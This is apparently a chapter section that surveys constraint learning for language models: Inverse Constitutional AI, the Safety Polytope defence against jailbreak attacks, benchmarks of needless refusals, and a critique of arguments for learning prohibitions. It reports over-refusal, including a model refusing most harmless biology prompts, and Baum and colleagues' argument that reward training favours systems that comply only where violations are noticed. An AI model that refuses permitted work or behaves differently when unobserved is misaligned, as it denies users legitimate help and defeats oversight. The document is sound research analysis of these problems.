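In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reverses the process. It starts with people's choices between pairs of answers and looks for a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce those choices. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, summarise the steps:

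1. A language model sees a chosen and a rejected answer and suggests principles that would explain the choice.
2. The program groups similar principles together.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model checks whether each principle supports, opposes or doesn't apply to each choice in the data.
5. The program keeps the principles that pass a set of thresholds.

The language model thus supplies the basis a designer would otherwise have to write. Like other passive learners, it can mistake a coincidence for a rule. For example, one suggested principle was to prefer the answer that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

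To get more general principles, Henneking and Beger changed the language model's instructions and chose the most typical principle from each group. In a second version, the model drafted principles from three similar comparisons at a time. The table shows how many choices a language model could reproduce from the resulting lists. As a control, the researchers used irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs.

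| Source of the choices | Original method | Better of the two new versions | Irrelevant principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rewritten to follow five known principles | 92% | 94% | 63% |
| Pairs of answers with clearly different ratings | 71% | 76% | 47% |
| Real judgements of harmlessness | 61% | 61% | 57% |

The method works when the choices follow clear principles. On real judgements of harmlessness, which matter most for learning prohibitions, the extracted principles were only about four percentage points better than irrelevant ones. The differences between the answers in that dataset are subtle, and people also struggle to guess which answer the raters chose. *Democratic ICAI* tries to recover more of the reasoning behind each choice by first having simulated people debate the choice.

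Even a good list of principles does not determine a decision. The rules in a constraint network all have to hold, but principles can conflict, and the list doesn't specify which one takes priority. Suppose one answer is accurate but long, and another is short and polite but contains a mistake. A majority vote among "be accurate", "be brief" and "be polite" picks the answer with the mistake, while a ranking that puts accuracy first picks the accurate one.

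Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying the same principles. One was a language model that read the whole list, and the other was a majority vote among the principles. The two agreed on only 73% of comparisons, when coin tosses would agree on 50%. The language model matched people's choices more often than the vote did (64.5% against 60.7%), perhaps because it added preferences of its own. Models also interpreted the principles differently. When two models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the same model asked twice. Filtering and rewriting the principles raised agreement between the language model and the vote to 78%, but did little to raise agreement between models.

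Because these principles come from comparisons, they describe which answer is better without identifying which are unacceptable. They are therefore closer to a readable reward than to a constraint network. To extract prohibitions, a program would also need something like Rho and Lee's option to reject every answer.

### Constraints described in words

Chua and colleagues propose learning constraints such as "do not reveal private data" from demonstrations of good and bad behaviour. In their much simpler experiment, an agent read sentences such as "You are in room (2, 1)" and had to cross a 5 × 5 grid without entering a dangerous room. Later, a second room became dangerous. The constraint the program learned contained no words, only a table with the probability that each move from each room would break the rule.

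In one version, a small language model called DistilBERT controlled the agent. With the learned constraint, it never entered a dangerous room, but it reached the goal in only 20% of attempts. With a hand-written constraint, it reached the goal in 90% of attempts and averaged less than 0.1 violations per attempt. The agent with the learned constraint may therefore have avoided dangerous rooms because it mostly failed to get anywhere. In a version without a language model, the learned constraint roughly halved violations before the second danger appeared, from 1.76 to 0.83 per attempt, and success rates stayed near 20% with or without it.

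TRACE and LLMAcq, described earlier, turn sentences into constraints, but they work on tasks with known variables, such as a film's decade or the cells of a Sudoku grid.

### Boundaries inside the model

As a language model reads or writes a text, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers. Chen and colleagues learn constraints on these numbers. They convert the list into features *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and each constraint limits a weighted sum of them:

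*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … ≤ limit

A text is safe if it satisfies every constraint. Geometrically, each constraint is a flat boundary, and together the boundaries enclose a region called a polytope, which gives the method its name, Safety Polytope (SaP).

Of the four substitutes, SaP is the closest to constraint acquisition. Its training penalises any boundary that excludes a safe text and requires every unsafe text to cross at least one boundary. Conacq draws the same conclusions from "yes" and "no" answers, but it keeps every possible explanation of a "no" until later answers rule it out, whereas SaP uses a rule of thumb to assign each unsafe text to one boundary. SaP's weights can also take any value, so it has no finite list of candidates to eliminate and no test of convergence.

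SaP checks the model's internal state before each token, without retraining the model. If the state is outside the boundaries, SaP looks for a small change that would bring it back inside, and the model continues from there. SaP was tested against nine methods of tricking models into harmful answers, after being trained on examples from the three most effective. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral 8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2 1.5B. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

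Ministral's answers under attack were often incoherent, though, so some of the improvement may have come from useless answers. Another test suggests that its boundaries excluded too much. When the software refused every request outside the boundaries instead of correcting the model's state, Ministral's general-knowledge score fell from 63% to 29%. Presumably the boundaries had classed many ordinary exam questions as unsafe, and the gentler corrections did little damage to the answers.

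Some boundaries specialised in particular kinds of harm, although nobody had given the program these categories. One responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying. These descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of numerical patterns. A person cannot read thousands of weights and know exactly what they forbid, as they can with a rule like "A and B never share a slot".

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, learned separate boundaries for each of 14 categories of harm. They first re-expressed the model's internal state so that only a few features were active at a time. Two boundaries were then enough for 12 of the categories in Qwen3.5-9B, and accuracy was about 95% to 99% in each category tested. The researchers took the test texts from the same dataset as the training texts and did not test deliberate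 attacks.

The features play the same role here as the basis does in constraint acquisition. If the model's internal state contains no information about whether a client has consented, no boundary can express a rule about consent.

### Needless refusals

An assistant that refuses every request never breaks a prohibition, so developers also have to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. This rate varies widely by subject and model.

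*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on 36 prompts about biological research, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of the time overall and 92% on the harmless third of the prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused none of the 36, and Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time. The rates also depended on how the researchers framed the prompts, with Nova Pro refusing 87% of the time under one alternative framing.

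Refusals of medical questions were much rarer. In *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, but 2% in Zulu and none in English or German.

According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a refusal can come from a separate classifier that blocks the request, from the model itself, or from a filter that removes the finished answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts for detecting needless refusals, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model would therefore have left almost three-quarters of the refusals in place.

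Counting refusals by searching for typical opening phrases can also mislead. On a mixed set of requests, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33%, but judging the whole answers gave 21%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, the search found too few refusals (7% instead of 11.5%) because the model declined in a more conversational way.

Reducing needless refusals doesn't have to make a model less capable. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changed the refusals in safety training examples, for instance by removing the refusal statement and keeping the reasons. This barely changed performance on six tests of general ability.

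### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should focus on learning what people reject. In his view, no finite set of examples can capture what makes one answer better than another, because accuracy, tone, length and other qualities depend on one another and on the situation. He considers prohibitions simpler because they are discrete, independent, checkable, stable and finite in number. Each new prohibition shrinks the set of permitted answers, and with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

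One of Cheng's examples of a prohibited behaviour is revealing private information. It is a good test of his premises because most people would agree with the prohibition.

He calls prohibitions discrete because each one either applies to an answer or does not. That is true of printing someone's passport number. But if an assistant mentions a person's age, profession and village, each detail reveals little, yet together they may identify the person. A designer can set a threshold for how much an answer may reveal, but then has to learn where to put it.

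Independence means that each prohibition is valid regardless of the others. Suppose Anna has applied for another job and someone asks the office assistant whether she has. Answering "yes" reveals private information, and answering "no" is a lie. If the assistant normally answers "no" for people who haven't applied, declining to answer also reveals that Anna has. People's rules can contradict one another, although Cheng describes prohibitions as non-conflicting. The rules in the earlier example did so, and QuAcq2 could learn them even though no complete example could satisfy them.

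Some prohibitions are easy to check. Software can verify that an answer has the requested format, and anyone can look up whether Paris is the capital of Germany. Checking whether a disclosure is improper is harder, because it requires knowing who will receive the information and what the person concerned has agreed to, and the text may not include either fact.

Cheng also says that prohibitions are stable, since a false statement doesn't become true in a different context. But a rule about disclosing a shopper's home address depends on the recipient, as in the earlier privacy example. A designer can make the rule stable by writing the exceptions into it: "Do not disclose an address unless the recipient needs it for a delivery and the customer has placed an order." Each exception adds variables to the rule, which increases the number of candidate rules.

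This growth weakens the claim that prohibitions are finite in a useful sense. "Private information" is one entry on Cheng's list, but it covers an enormous number of situations. Even a finite set of rules can take too many answers to learn. If text length is capped, the number of possible rankings is also finite, so finiteness alone does not favour prohibitions.

Each prohibition can only shrink the permitted set, as Cheng writes, but false prohibitions shrink it too, and nothing in the process indicates when to stop. He also writes that one "undesirable" label decisively excludes a region of possible answers, while a "desirable" label provides little information. In constraint acquisition, the "desirable" label is usually more informative, because a rejection does not show which rule the example broke. A learner that sees only rejected answers also cannot discover that it forbids too much.

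Cheng offers no new experiments, but cites several methods that work well with negative feedback:

| Method | What Cheng reports | Why it is limited evidence for his claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Sample Reinforcement | Penalising only wrong reasoning matches standard training on mathematics | Someone has to know the right answer to identify the wrong ones |
| Distributional Dispreference Optimization | Training works with only the answers people liked less | An answer can be worse than another without being unacceptable |
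| Negative Preference Optimization | A model can forget chosen material | The developers already have a list of what it should forget |
| Kahneman–Tversky Optimization | Separate labels can replace comparisons | It uses "desirable" labels as well as "undesirable" ones |
| Constitutional AI | It beats ordinary RLHF on harmlessness | It also trains on comparisons, which a language model makes |

These results suggest that a language model that already writes well can often improve when trained only on what to avoid, because it has other plausible answers to give instead. They do not show that a program can discover a complete and correct set of prohibitions.

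Cheng also blames comparisons for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and asking "What is wrong with this answer?" might make them more careful. But raters who share the user's mistaken belief won't report the error whichever question they are asked.

Cheng's final proposal is more modest than his argument. He would use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency, and preferences for helpfulness, creativity and tone. Many control systems combine constraints and rewards in a similar way. Cases like privacy are difficult because Cheng places them among the prohibitions, even though they depend on context as much as preferences do.

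### When training turns a prohibition into a price

Even when a program learns the right prohibition, developers can enforce it badly. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that training by reward can teach a prohibition only as a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh. Training also applies the penalty only when someone or something notices the violation, so it cannot favour a system that always complies over one that complies only where violations would be noticed.

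Their example is an assistant that negotiates a deal by email and must not disclose private messages. Under this rule, closing the deal is no reason to disclose anything, however valuable the deal is. The rule can still have exceptions, such as warning someone about a threat to their safety. With a finite penalty for disclosure, the assistant could still disclose messages to close a valuable enough deal. An infinite penalty would prevent that, but it would also prevent the warning. A constraint that includes the exception would allow the warning and still prevent disclosure for the sake of the deal.

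Baum and colleagues want developers to make the most important forbidden actions unavailable, for example by not giving an assistant access to files it must not read. Messages to recipients the user hasn't authorised could go through a separate checkpoint, where a person decides on exceptions. They accept that penalties are good enough for rules people are willing to trade off, such as minor speed limits. They also accept that vaguer rules, such as those against misleading framing, will still depend on the model's own behaviour and on human oversight.

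Their argument is about what rewards can teach, and they acknowledge that a network might still come to treat a rule as absolute, although they think tests of its behaviour could not prove it. A developer could reply that a penalty works if it exceeds any gain the system will ever face. That may be true of a robot with a few known tasks, but nobody can list all the gains available to a general-purpose assistant.

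This objection applies to learned constraints whenever developers enforce them through training. Safe RLHF and PbCRL both set a limit but enforce it with a multiplier that acts as a penalty. In the earlier flower-bed example, the constrained robot calculated a new multiplier for each delivery. After a language model is trained, nobody recalculates the multiplier for each request, so the model may lose a constraint's main advantage over a fixed penalty. SaP avoids this problem because it makes its corrections while the model writes and independently of reward, but its boundaries are approximate and hard to inspect.

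The best reply is to separate learning a rule from enforcing it. *Norms at a Price*, an earlier paper by Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), suggests that a system could learn the content of its rules from people's corrections, as long as it stores the rules in a form people can inspect and a separate layer enforces them. Incomplete corrections will produce incomplete rules, but people can see and dispute the rules, and compliance with them doesn't depend on what the model has learned to value.

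Constraint acquisition produces rules of this kind. For the office assistant, a designer could define variables for the attachment type, recipient, purpose and client's consent. The program could then ask the office manager about specific cases, such as sending an invoice to a supplier or a payroll file to an accountant. Once the manager has checked the learned rules, ordinary software could apply them to every outgoing message, regardless of what the language model would gain by breaking them.

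This works best for facts that software can read directly, such as the recipient's address or the folder an attachment came from. If an otherwise ordinary email hints that a client is ill, another learned model will usually have to recognise the hint as medical information before any rule can apply. That model will sometimes miss a disclosure or hold back a harmless message. Baum and colleagues accept that this part of the system remains open to attack. The checkpoint can send doubtful messages to the manager, but if it sends too many, she will have to read most of the office's emails.
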